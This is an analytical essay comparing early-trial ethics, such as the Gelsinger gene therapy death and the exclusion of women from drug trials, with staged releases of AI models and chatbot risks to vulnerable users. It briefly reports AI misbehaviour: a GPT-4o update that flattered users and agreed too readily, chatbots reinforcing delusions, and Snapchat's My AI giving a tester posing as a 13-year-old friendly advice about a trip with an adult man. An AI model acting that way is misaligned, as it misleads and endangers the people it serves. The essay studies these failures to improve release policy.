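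James Wilson and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania wanted to use a disabled adenovirus, a relative of the common cold virus, to carry a working copy of the gene into the liver. They planned six small groups and gave each group about three times the dose of the one before, from 2 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight up to 600 billion. Each participant received a single infusion into the artery that supplies the liver. The investigators aimed to find a safe dose and did not expect anyone to benefit.

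The investigators first planned to enrol dying newborns. Wilson (2009), in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency*, explained that they rejected this plan because the parents would have had to decide while their child was in danger of death or brain damage, which he called coercive. Adults with mild disease could decide for themselves. The investigators also feared they would not recognise a dangerous reaction in a baby who was already dying. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at their university, advised them to use adults, and Wilson said that families of affected children agreed.

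A federal advisory committee on gene research approved the plan in December 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. Some members objected to enrolling people with mild disease. One reviewer would have found the trial more acceptable if it had enrolled children whose lives were at risk and delivered the virus through a vein instead of straight to the liver. The investigators agreed to use a vein. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, later asked them to go back to the liver artery, and nobody told the committee about the change.

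Gelsinger was 18, the youngest person in the trial. He was "stable" only in a loose sense. In December 1998 he had fallen into a coma and needed a ventilator, but he had recovered and his disease was generally under control. He took unpaid leave from his job to join the trial, which did not pay him. He told his father that, at worst, he would die and help doctors save sick babies.

On 13 September 1999 he became the second person to receive the highest dose. About 18 hours later he was confused and jaundiced, which none of the earlier participants had been. His immune system had reacted violently to the virus, his organs failed, and he died on 17 September.

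The philosopher Julian Savulescu later argued that the investigators had chosen the wrong group. He defined expected harm as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, and measured its size against what would have happened to the person without the trial. For illustration, he assumed that Gelsinger would otherwise have lived 50 more years at a quality of 0.8, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health, and put the chance of a fatal reaction at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is 0.8 × 50 ÷ 10,000, or 0.004 years of healthy life, about a day and a half. A newborn who would have died of the disease anyway would lose nothing by dying in the trial. Savulescu saw no good reason to prefer a small expected harm to none, even when the person consents, and thought that the ethics reviewers had given consent too much weight. Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu repeated the view that severely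 affected infants should have gone first in *The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing* (2016).

Savulescu's method is sound, but his inputs are open to question. A little over 4,000 people had taken part in gene therapy studies by then, so one death suggests a risk nearer 1 in 4,000, and the risk at the top dose of a new virus was presumably higher than average. That strengthens the case against enrolling Gelsinger. But the newborns also had something to lose, because if about half of them could reach the age of five, a fatal reaction would have taken years of life from some of them. Sick newborns might also have been more likely to react badly, and a tenfold higher risk would cancel a tenfold smaller loss. Savulescu's conclusion holds best for babies with almost no chance of survival, and doctors would have had to be able to identify them.

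Wilson came to question the decision, though he noted that starting with sicker and younger patients raises its own ethical problems. Later researchers working on the same disease have made both choices. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *First patient treated with groundbreaking gene therapy trial* (2025) describes a London trial whose first patient was a 14-month-old boy. *Durable efficacy and safety of DTX301* reports an early trial of another therapy, DTX301, in 11 adults whose disease had appeared late. In a larger trial with 37 patients, DTX301 cut ammonia levels by 18%, according to NeurologyLive's *DTX301 Gene Therapy Lowers Ammonia Levels in Ornithine Transcarbamylase Deficiency* (2026).

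### Rule-breaking and money at Pennsylvania

Investigators from several federal agencies found problems unrelated to the choice between adults and babies. Gelsinger should not have received the infusion that day, because his liver was not working well enough to meet the entry requirements. Wilson said that the plan set a limit for ammonia in the blood, that Gelsinger's readings moved above and below it, and that the doctors considered this unimportant. The written plan did not specify when to take the reading. The team had already raised the limit once, from 50 to 70 micromoles per litre.

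Some earlier participants had suffered liver reactions severe enough that the trial plan required a pause. The team neither paused the trial nor promptly reported the reactions to the FDA. It also failed to make a promised change to the entry rules that would have excluded more people at risk of liver damage.

The animal evidence was more ambiguous. Monkeys had died after receiving an earlier version of the virus at about 17 times Gelsinger's dose, and the team had reported those deaths to the regulators. In a separate cancer project, more monkeys later died after receiving older versions of the virus, while those that received the newer version survived. Wilson's team discussed these later results, decided that they added nothing new, and planned to put them in an annual report. The FDA thought the team should have reported them at once.

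Participants were not told about the monkey deaths or the serious reactions in earlier volunteers. Gelsinger's father, Paul, wrote in *Seeking justice for my son* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2009) that nobody had warned him or his son about the monkeys. He defended the doctors at first because, after talking to one of them, he believed the therapy was already working in people. He changed his mind three months after his son's death, when he learned at a public meeting that it had never worked in anyone.

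Wilson had also founded a company, Genovo, that held rights to his discoveries. Genovo gave his institute more than $4 million a year, and he and his family owned 30% of it. The consent form disclosed in one sentence that Wilson, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in a successful outcome, but gave no amounts. When a university committee reviewed the arrangement in 1995, the draft minutes included a question about how to avoid liability if a patient died. Steinbrook reports that the final minutes left it out. In 2000 another company agreed to buy Genovo. The deal gave Wilson shares then worth about $13.5 million, although their price later plummeted.

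The US Department of Justice alleged that the study should have ended after reactions in earlier participants, and that the investigators had misreported their findings (*U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death*, University of Pennsylvania Almanac, 2005). The university and a children's hospital in Washington each paid a little over $500,000 to settle. Neither the institutions nor the three lead investigators admitted the allegations, but Wilson wrote four years later that a number of them had merit and that he was responsible.

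### What the choice of adults caused

Choosing adults meant that a fatal reaction, if one occurred, would kill someone who probably had decades left to live, though it did not make the virus any more dangerous.

The failure to pause was probably the most important breach. If the team had stopped when its own plan required, Gelsinger would probably not have received the highest dose that September. Turning him away because of his ammonia level would have saved him, but somebody else might then have received the same dose, and nobody knows whether that person would have died. The first person given that dose, a 19-year-old woman, had a fever, flu-like symptoms and temporary changes in her blood tests. A decade later, Wilson still could not explain why Gelsinger's reaction was so different.

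Better disclosure might have led Gelsinger to refuse, but he was unusually determined and had tried to join at 17, when he was too young. The effect of Wilson's financial interest is even harder to trace. Wilson denied that it had influenced any clinical decision, but later conceded that no one in his position could prove this. The conflict of interest also extended to the decision about whom to enroll, because Caplan belonged to the department that Wilson chaired.

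Even an honest and careful trial in stable adults might have killed one of them, and Savulescu's objection would still fully apply. If a careless trial in newborns had killed a baby, the doctors might have blamed the disease. The investigators had cited the risk of such a mistake as a reason for choosing adults, and it turned out to be a good one. Gelsinger had been well enough to walk into the hospital, which helped doctors see that the virus had killed him.

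### Project Glasswing and GPT-6 Astra

The closest AI counterpart to starting with patients is giving a dangerous ability to defenders before attackers get it. Claude Mythos Preview can find security flaws in software and write code that exploits them, which is useful both for repairing flaws and for breaking in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, says the model outperforms all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, for 27 years.

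Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use. The company expected other developers to have similar models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards, so waiting was also dangerous for software companies with hidden flaws, as it is for patients with a progressive disease.

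By late May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to an Anthropic update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model in an earlier version. These are large gains for organisations that have engineers available to fix the flaws.

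Fixes came more slowly for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were high or critical. Anthropic then reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them by the time of the update. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. In June the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes. Finding a flaw makes software safer only after someone fixes it and users install the fix, and the flaw must be kept secret until then.

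Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. The criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

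OpenAI gave defenders a much shorter head start with GPT-6 Astra in September. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown flaws without human oversight. OpenAI's staff had been using it for weeks. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the model went next to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers due to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

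Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the first step was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities. A few days' delay gives them very little time if a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix. Withholding the strongest abilities from ordinary users probably protected more people than the delay did. It also let OpenAI sell the rest of the model without waiting for defenders to finish.

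### Closer comparisons than a safety trial

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its partners a powerful model, and their main job was to use it to secure their own systems. Anthropic also promised to publish what it learned within 90 days. The project was quite different from a phase I trial, in which any benefit to the participant is incidental.

The "least to lose" argument also fails here. Anthropic chose partners because an attack on their software could be catastrophic, and a serious mistake by the model inside one of those organisations could be catastrophic for the same reason. A power company could gain a great deal from a model that finds flaws in its software, but it could lose just as much if the model damaged its systems. Only the potential benefit and the danger of waiting can justify giving such an organisation early access, so developers need good evidence about the model's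 safety first.

A closer equivalent in medicine is expanded access, also called compassionate use, in which a doctor treats a patient with an unapproved drug outside a trial. The FDA allows it when the patient has a serious or life-threatening condition, no satisfactory alternative and no way into a trial. The possible benefit must justify the risk, and the treatment must not interfere with the trials needed for approval.

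Most of these conditions transfer well to AI. The one about alternatives is the most useful, because many defenders already have an alternative. Anthropic said that publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, and that customers had used one of these models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. An organisation that has not yet tried a public model has a weak claim to a restricted one, however important its software is. The condition about trials also matters, because giving defenders a model as an emergency measure does not replace safety testing. A developer should not count their satisfaction as evidence that the model is ready for the public.

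The priority order for a scarce vaccine is a better guide to choosing among defenders. When the first covid-19 vaccines arrived in December 2020, American officials recommended that health workers and care home residents go first. The residents were the most likely to die, while health workers were at high risk of infection and other people needed them to stay well. A company whose code runs inside thousands of other organisations has a claim like the health workers', because repairing its software protects people who will never use the model. Anthropic included many such suppliers in its June group.

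The vaccine comparison has limits. Officials rationed vaccines because manufacturers could not make doses fast enough, and each extra dose was good for nearly everyone. Anthropic limits access to its model mainly because each extra user might misuse it or lose control of it. Officials giving out a vaccine want to reach the end of the queue as soon as they can, but a developer needs a reason to believe that it can safely give the next group access. Pfizer and Moderna had also tested their vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers before anyone in the American queue got a dose.

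### Choosing and vetting the defenders

Van Kempen and colleagues describe a scheme for choosing the first recipients of pig hearts. Doctors consider medical need, capacity to benefit and the patient's own choice, and exclude patients who are unlikely to follow the treatment. The scheme applies surprisingly well to AI. Anthropic's criterion of catastrophic attack measures need, and its security requirements serve the same purpose as the exclusion rule.

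Capacity to benefit should get more weight than it did at first. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software may have the greatest need in the programme but no time to act on 50 flaw reports. Giving that person a better tool for finding flaws may make things worse. Money and engineers would help more, and Anthropic has moved in this direction. It gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at the launch, and in August it added a $35 million fund of usage credits to help developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). However, the credits only cover use of the model, so they do not pay volunteers for their work.

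Developers also need to write their criteria precisely. Wilson's team had a numerical limit for ammonia and still argued afterwards about whether Gelsinger had met it. The criterion "could be catastrophic" is far looser, and the company applying it also sells the product. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. They would qualify on need alone, since much of the world's software runs on their systems, but an outsider cannot tell how Anthropic weighed a less obvious case. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place to house such projects. That body could also choose the partners.

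In October Anthropic replaced the single list of partners with three tiers, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier with a government identity document, and may have to take a live selfie. The middle tier is for organisations that test defences by attacking them, and allows up to 75 users. The highest tier allows up to 25 users, covers systems such as power grids and payments between banks, and involves a review with the US government. Applicants for the highest tier must explain what they cannot do with the middle one, a requirement similar to the FDA's condition about alternatives. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members straight into the highest tier.

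The rules reflect common ways that access control fails. Attackers steal login keys, so even in the lowest tier an organisation must replace them at least every seven days. Employees can misuse their access, so the upper tiers require background checks. Outsiders can reach a model through an approved company's product, so Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic enforces some of these rules through its software, but for others, including the background checks, it relies on the organisation's own statement that it complies.

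Vetting also keeps out some people who should have access. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block legitimate work by approved users, and that heavy demand has delayed reviews for the middle tier beyond the two-week target. Defenders can also lose access entirely. In 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A security team that plans its repairs around a restricted model therefore needs another way to finish them.

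A leak is still the more damaging failure. After using the model for a month, a defender holds a list of serious flaws it has not yet repaired, some in software that other organisations also run. Anthropic can withdraw access from a partner that breaks the rules, but it cannot take back that list once somebody has copied it.

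## The view that the first group should resemble future users, including vulnerable people

The organisations in Project Glasswing and an AI company's own engineers are very different from most of the people who eventually use a chatbot. A developer can learn little from their experience about how its model responds to a 15-year-old who mentions self-harm, or a widower who talks to it every night.

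In medicine, van Kempen and colleagues found eight publications saying that a diverse first group shows how particular kinds of patient respond, and seven saying that it spreads risks and benefits more fairly. Few people would object to including both sexes and a range of ages. It is harder to decide whether to include people whom a faulty product could badly hurt.

### Two ideas of vulnerability

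A vulnerable person is more likely than others to be harmed or wronged, because of their condition or their situation. Research codes used to list vulnerable groups, typically children, prisoners and people with mental disorders, because their drafters worried mainly about consent. *Chasing 'vulnerability' across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki* (Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis, 2025) traces how the World Medical Association moved away from lists. The Declaration's 2000 revision gave five examples of vulnerable groups. The 2008 revision kept only two criteria, coercion and undue influence, and the 2013 revision named no groups. The 2024 revision takes account of circumstances, describing people as being in "a situation of more vulnerability".

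The Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna, who did much to develop the newer idea, thinks of vulnerability as layers that a person can gain or lose. In an example of hers, retold in *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration*, a woman becomes vulnerable if she lives in a country that restricts women's reproductive rights, and more so if she is also poor and cannot read, but not simply because she is a woman. Even healthy volunteers can be vulnerable in this sense if they badly need the money.

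In *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, Luna treats each layer of vulnerability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, that does no damage until something triggers it. She calls this trigger a stimulus condition. Some layers cascade, creating or worsening others. Researchers should avoid making a layer worse, remove it where they can, and otherwise reduce it.

Layers of vulnerability describe chatbot users better than a list of vulnerable groups does. Suppose a man with no psychiatric history loses his job, sleeps badly and starts talking to a chatbot at night. He belongs to no group on the list. The stimulus condition might be a model that agrees too readily with his theory about why he was fired. A cascade begins if the conversations then replace his friends, because he has fewer people to contradict the theory and more reason to go back to the chatbot.

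Layers are much harder to administer, though. A speaker in Edinburgh Law School's *Episode 14 Transcript. Vulnerability as Layers Vulnerability Part 6* (2021) admitted that people like tidy taxonomies and that the alternative is to think through each situation. An ethics committee can do that for 40 volunteers, but a developer cannot do it for millions of users. Researchers also struggle to spot the layers in advance. *Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19* (2026) aimed to recruit the most vulnerable people in communities in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam, but the researchers did not know who those people were when the study began. Local informants mostly listed groups, which may have left out people at risk. In *Layered vulnerability and researchers’ responsibilities*, a study of Kenyan adolescents living with HIV, some vulnerabilities became clear only after the research began.

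A developer therefore needs both a fixed rule for children, who have a good deal in common as a group, and monitoring that can detect when any other user gets into difficulty.

### Arguments for exclusion and for inclusion

The World Medical Association's current *Declaration of Helsinki* recognizes that excluding people in vulnerable situations from research can harm them, because they may have distinctive health needs and leaving them out can make existing disparities worse. But it allows researchers to include people in particularly vulnerable situations only if the research responds to their needs. It also requires that either a less vulnerable group could not take their place or excluding them would worsen the disparities.

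PREPARED, a research ethics project that commented on the draft, asked for the wording that vulnerable people be "fairly and responsibly" included. It also persuaded the drafters to keep the older phrase about "being wronged", because researchers who deceive participants can wrong them without harming them. In the same way, an AI companion that tells a lonely person it loves them may wrong that person even if their mood improves.

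The case for exclusion is strongest at the start, when the developer knows least. A person in a psychotic episode may be unable to weigh a risk that even the developer cannot describe. In the Leiden review, doubt about the capacity to consent was by far the most common reason for excluding vulnerable people, cited in 17 publications. Five raised the therapeutic misconception, which is a particular danger with a chatbot that answers like a therapist. The worst outcome, a suicide, is irreversible. Many faults that would hurt a vulnerable user, such as wrong advice about medicines, also appear in conversations with people who can disregard them without harm, so a developer has no excuse for discovering those faults through somebody in crisis.

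A good argument for inclusion is that excluding vulnerable people from the test doesn't keep them from using the product. A patient left out of a drug trial will later get the drug from a doctor, who can start with a low dose and watch for problems, but a person in distress can use a public chatbot without any such supervision. In psychiatry, according to *Shared decision making in mental health*, the "vulnerable" label has led to people with mental illness being overprotected and excluded from research, so researchers know too little about how to help them. Van Kempen and colleagues also warn against automatic exclusion and would rather make people less vulnerable, for instance by taking more care over consent.

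Some effects also occur only in the people at risk. One publication in the Leiden review argued that researchers might be unable to get essential data on laboratory-grown liver tissue for children without enrolling children. Similarly, a developer who observes only people without delusions cannot find out whether a model strengthens delusions.

These arguments apply at different times. In the first days of a release, a developer can learn plenty from less vulnerable users and has good reason to exclude vulnerable people. Just before a public launch, excluding them does very little to protect them, because within days they will be using the same model with nobody monitoring them.

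### How protecting women moved the risk elsewhere

American drug regulation shows what can happen when regulators protect a group by excluding it. In the 1940s and 1950s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES) to prevent miscarriage, and about 20 years later many of the women's daughters had reproductive abnormalities and a raised risk of vaginal cancer. Thalidomide, which pregnant women took mostly outside the United States, caused more than 10,000 birth defects.

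In 1977 the FDA responded with a guideline recommending that companies keep any premenopausal woman who could become pregnant out of phase I and early phase II trials until animal studies of reproduction were complete and there was some sign that the drug worked. Women with life-threatening diseases were exempt. The reasoning was respectable, since early trials often started before those animal studies had finished and offered no clear medical benefit to outweigh possible damage to a foetus.

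The FDA's *Gender Studies in Product Development* records the later objections to the rule. Critics asked why the agency assumed that women could not avoid pregnancy during a trial, and why it should decide for women that protecting a foetus outweighed all their other interests. They also said that the rule was being applied more widely than intended. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, agreed in 1994 that the guideline, though it was about early trials, had led to the widespread exclusion of women from large later trials.

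The FDA reversed the policy in July 1993. Arthur Caplan, who would later advise the investigators in the Gelsinger trial, told the Los Angeles Times that the change showed a move from concern about foetuses and liability to "taking women’s health issues very seriously". Companies were slow to follow. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Plans to Get Tough On Clinical Trials That Don’t Include Women* reported that about a quarter of some 4,000 trials over a three-year period still excluded women of childbearing age solely because they might become pregnant. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then examined 36 applications to market new drugs. Its report *Women's Health* (2001) found that women made up 52% of all participants but only 22% of those in the first safety trials, which set the doses for later trials.

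Some of the consequences appeared after the drugs went on sale. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2001) found that eight of ten prescription drugs that companies withdrew between 1997 and 2000 had posed greater risks to women. For four of the eight, this may simply be because more women took them, but both sexes widely used the other four. Three of those, the antihistamines Seldane and Hismanal and the stomach drug Propulsid, could trigger a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Women are more susceptible to it, probably because the interval between their heart contractions is naturally longer and they have less of the male hormones that protect against it. The FDA had approved Seldane in 1985, Hismanal in 1988 and Propulsid on 29 July 1993, a week after it published the new policy.

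The timing is consistent with the exclusion having caused the harm, but does not prove it. The disturbance is rare, so a small early trial would probably have missed it even if half the volunteers had been women. But such a trial could have measured how much the drug lengthened the interval in women, which would have been a useful warning.

The sleeping pill zolpidem is a more famous but less clear case. In *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (2013), the FDA reported that some patients still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving. The agency lowered the recommended starting dose of the ordinary pill to 5 milligrams for women, but recommended either 5 or 10 for men. In *Sex Distribution of Clinical Trial Participants*, Kaplan, Song and colleagues (2025) say that doses based on men had led to toxic overdoses in women. Other pharmacologists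 dispute this, arguing that women have higher blood levels of the drug but that nobody has shown they are more impaired.

Including a group in a trial does little for its members if nobody analyses their results separately, and a lack of such analysis may have been a bigger problem than missing data. In about a third of the applications GAO examined, the drug reached higher concentrations in lighter people, such as women, but the FDA's reviewers did not comment in their summaries on the lack of different doses for men and women.

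*From Protectionism to Access* calls the view that researchers systematically excluded women to their detriment "highly controversial". The imbalance between men and women in trials has since shrunk. In American trials from 2008 to 2019, women made up 46.2% of participants in phase II and 52.3% in phase III, according to *Demographic recruitment bias of adults in United States randomized clinical trials*.

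The replacement for the 1977 rule is probably the most useful part of this history. *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs* (2026) describes three safeguards. Researchers study the drug's effect on reproduction in animals, tie women's enrolment to the results, and ask participants to take pregnancy tests and use contraception or abstain from sex. The old guideline excluded nearly all women at the start, but they can now join when specific conditions are met.

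The 1977 rule is an imperfect comparison for AI because it was mainly meant to prevent danger to a foetus, and most of the women it excluded faced no special danger themselves. People in a mental health crisis, by contrast, are a small minority and are personally at risk. The history is good evidence that exclusion causes hidden harm, but it does not show that people in crisis should be among the first users.

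### Chatbot users in crisis

Many people ask chatbots for personal advice or use them for company. The best-known estimates of how many are in trouble come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The last column of the table applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users that Altman claimed earlier that month. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* did the same calculation for the first row.

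| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI produced these figures by writing detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, reviewing them with outside clinicians, and using a detection system to look for matches in real traffic. The figures are now more than a year old, and the company called them its best estimates at the time and warned that they might change substantially.

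The estimates are based on signs in conversations, and nobody examined the users. OpenAI accepted some false alarms so that its system would miss fewer real cases, but false alarms can greatly inflate estimates for conditions this rare. If the system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, most of the figure for psychosis and mania. The system could also miss cases, since many people in crisis never mention it. The categories overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. Some of these users would have been ill anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them.

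They do show that a public launch reaches a very large number of people in distress. They also show how late OpenAI began to test for some of the risks, since it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models only in this announcement. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. The previous version's score is low partly because OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains. Even so, the public had been using that version since August.

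Dependence is harder to study than crisis because it develops slowly. In 2025 researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that experts worry chatbots encourage dependence and reinforce harmful thoughts, particularly in people with a history of mental health problems.

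OpenAI did not break its estimates down by age, which leaves a large gap. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. Better data may come from California, which from July 2027 will require companion chatbot operators to report each year how often they have referred users to crisis services.

### Age limits and restricted launches

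Companies have mostly handled children through age rules in their terms of use. OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT and asks for a parent's permission below 18. Anthropic requires users of Claude to be adults. Google instead staged the release of its Bard chatbot by age, opening it to adults in March 2023 and to teenagers in most countries eight months later, with extra safeguards.

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, did things in the opposite order. It admitted teenagers early on and barred them from open-ended conversations only in November 2025, after several families had sued. One plaintiff was the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself. The equivalent in drug development would be giving a medicine to children early on and withdrawing it from them only after lawsuits.

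An age limit that relies on users to give their real birth date can also backfire. A 14-year-old who claims to be 20 still gets the chatbot, but without the protections meant for teenagers, and the company counts any harm as harm to an adult. As with the drugs, the risk has moved to where nobody is looking for it. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating ages from how people use ChatGPT and giving a more restricted version to those it judges to be under 18. That is an improvement if the estimates are accurate, which outsiders would need the error rates to judge.

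Developers learn almost nothing about how a system affects vulnerable people if they launch it only to businesses. None of the 20 partners that first received GPT-5.6 Sol employed children. Employees may confide in a chatbot at work, but most will be careful about what they type on an employer's account. Businesses also often instruct the model to stick to a narrow task.

A launch restricted to subscribers is more informative, because subscribers include people who are depressed or lonely. Heavy users have the most reason to pay, so dependence may be more common among subscribers than among the public, but the company has to look for it. Snapchat, an app popular with teenagers, gave its chatbot My AI to paying subscribers in February 2023. The following month, a technology campaigner posed as a 13-year-old girl and got friendly advice from the chatbot about a trip with a 31-year-old man.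 Snapchat opened My AI to all its users in April.

OpenAI made a related mistake in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o. The small share of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too much. It later said it should have paid closer attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The trial group may well have included some of those people, but OpenAI was measuring whether users approved of the answers, and people often approve of flattery.

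### Simulated users, then supported adults, then everyone

A middle position would include vulnerable people before general release, but not at the start. First, clinicians, researchers or other AI models would play users in distress. Next, a small number of adults at higher risk would use the system with clinical support, and the developer would monitor their results separately.

Simulation is inexpensive and puts no patient at risk. Testers can pretend to be 13, or to believe that the neighbours are stealing their thoughts, and can keep the conversation going for days. Safeguards can weaken during long conversations, and OpenAI has created a separate set of tests for this. But testers cannot show what a real person would do after closing the app, and tests built around the last model's failures may miss new kinds of failure in the next model.

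Before moving from simulated users to real ones, a developer should show that the new model does at least as well as the current one on every type of case, including cases written by people who had no part in training it. The clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a single pass mark would hide a lot of disagreement. The developer would do better to set an absolute standard for the few failures that nearly every clinician would condemn, such as explaining a method of suicide or confirming a delusion, and to judge the rest by comparison with the current model.

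The second step has a precedent. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half of them used it for four weeks, while the others waited. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be in danger or when Therabot gave an inappropriate answer. On average, symptoms improved more among those who used it.

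A developer of a general chatbot could run a similar study, with some changes. Participants would need to understand that the chatbot is not a treatment. The comparison group should use the existing model, because most of these people would otherwise be using some chatbot. The first participants should be adults in stable condition who already have a clinician, and an independent ethics committee should approve the plan. People in an acute suicidal crisis or a psychotic episode should not take part, since they may be unable to consent and need immediate care. A four-week study would also fit into a normal release, since Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview to themselves, or nearly so, for six weeks.

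Before general release, the developer should show that these adults did no worse with the new model than with the old one, as rated by both the adults and their clinicians. The study would be too small to reveal rare harms, so the developer also needs monitoring that can detect users in crisis after release, and a tested way to withdraw the model quickly. Teenagers should come later still, once the company has evidence from adults and has measured how often its age checks fail. A study with teenagers would need their agreement and a parent's.

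The main objection to this sequence is that delay can hurt the people it is meant to protect. By OpenAI's estimate, the October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. If the company had held it back for a four-week study, people in crisis would have spent another month with the worse model. An update that mainly fixes known failures should therefore need less evidence than a new model with new abilities. A developer could release such an update after the simulated tests and run the supported study during the release.

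## The view that hand-picked early access should be short or avoided

Some critics object to anyone being hand-picked for early access to a new model, whether they are the developer's staff, defenders of widely used software or volunteers in a supported study. They argue that hand-picking keeps useful tools from everyone else, gives those chosen an advantage over their competitors, makes them reluctant to criticise whoever chose them, and gives too much power to the people who choose. These critics can accept testing before release, and even some delay, as long as no favoured group uses the product in the meantime.

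### The cost of waiting

The nearest medical parallel is the campaign for AIDS drugs in the late 1980s. People with AIDS were dying faster than researchers could finish trials, and many were too ill, or lived too far away, to join one. Activists argued that keeping experimental drugs inside small trials did not protect people who would die before the results came. In 1989 the FDA let Bristol-Myers give the unapproved drug ddI to patients who could not join its trials, while the trials continued, and thousands of people took it that way. Some researchers worried that nobody would join a trial if they could get the drug outside one.

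This argument applies only partly to AI, because a model that can break into computers endangers people other than its user. The activists' case better fits the many uses that endanger nobody, such as debugging a payroll system.

For those uses, the harm from waiting is mostly commercial. A company will not be ruined because a competitor got a better coding model two weeks earlier, but the harm builds up over repeated releases. If a developer releases a stronger model every two months and gives the same partners each one a month early, those partners have a better model than their rivals half the time, although no single head start lasts longer than a month. Companies seem to have noticed this advantage. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called trusted-partner status possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

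### How the US government came to choose the first users

The whitelist grew out of an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. Officials had been worried about AI-assisted hacking since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

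The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer could ask whether an unreleased model counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to select the trusted partners who would get the model next. The order ruled out any mandatory licence.

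The 30 days in the order cover only the government's own access before the model goes to partners, though people often describe them as a limit on how long the public might wait. The order does not limit how long the partners may then have the model to themselves.

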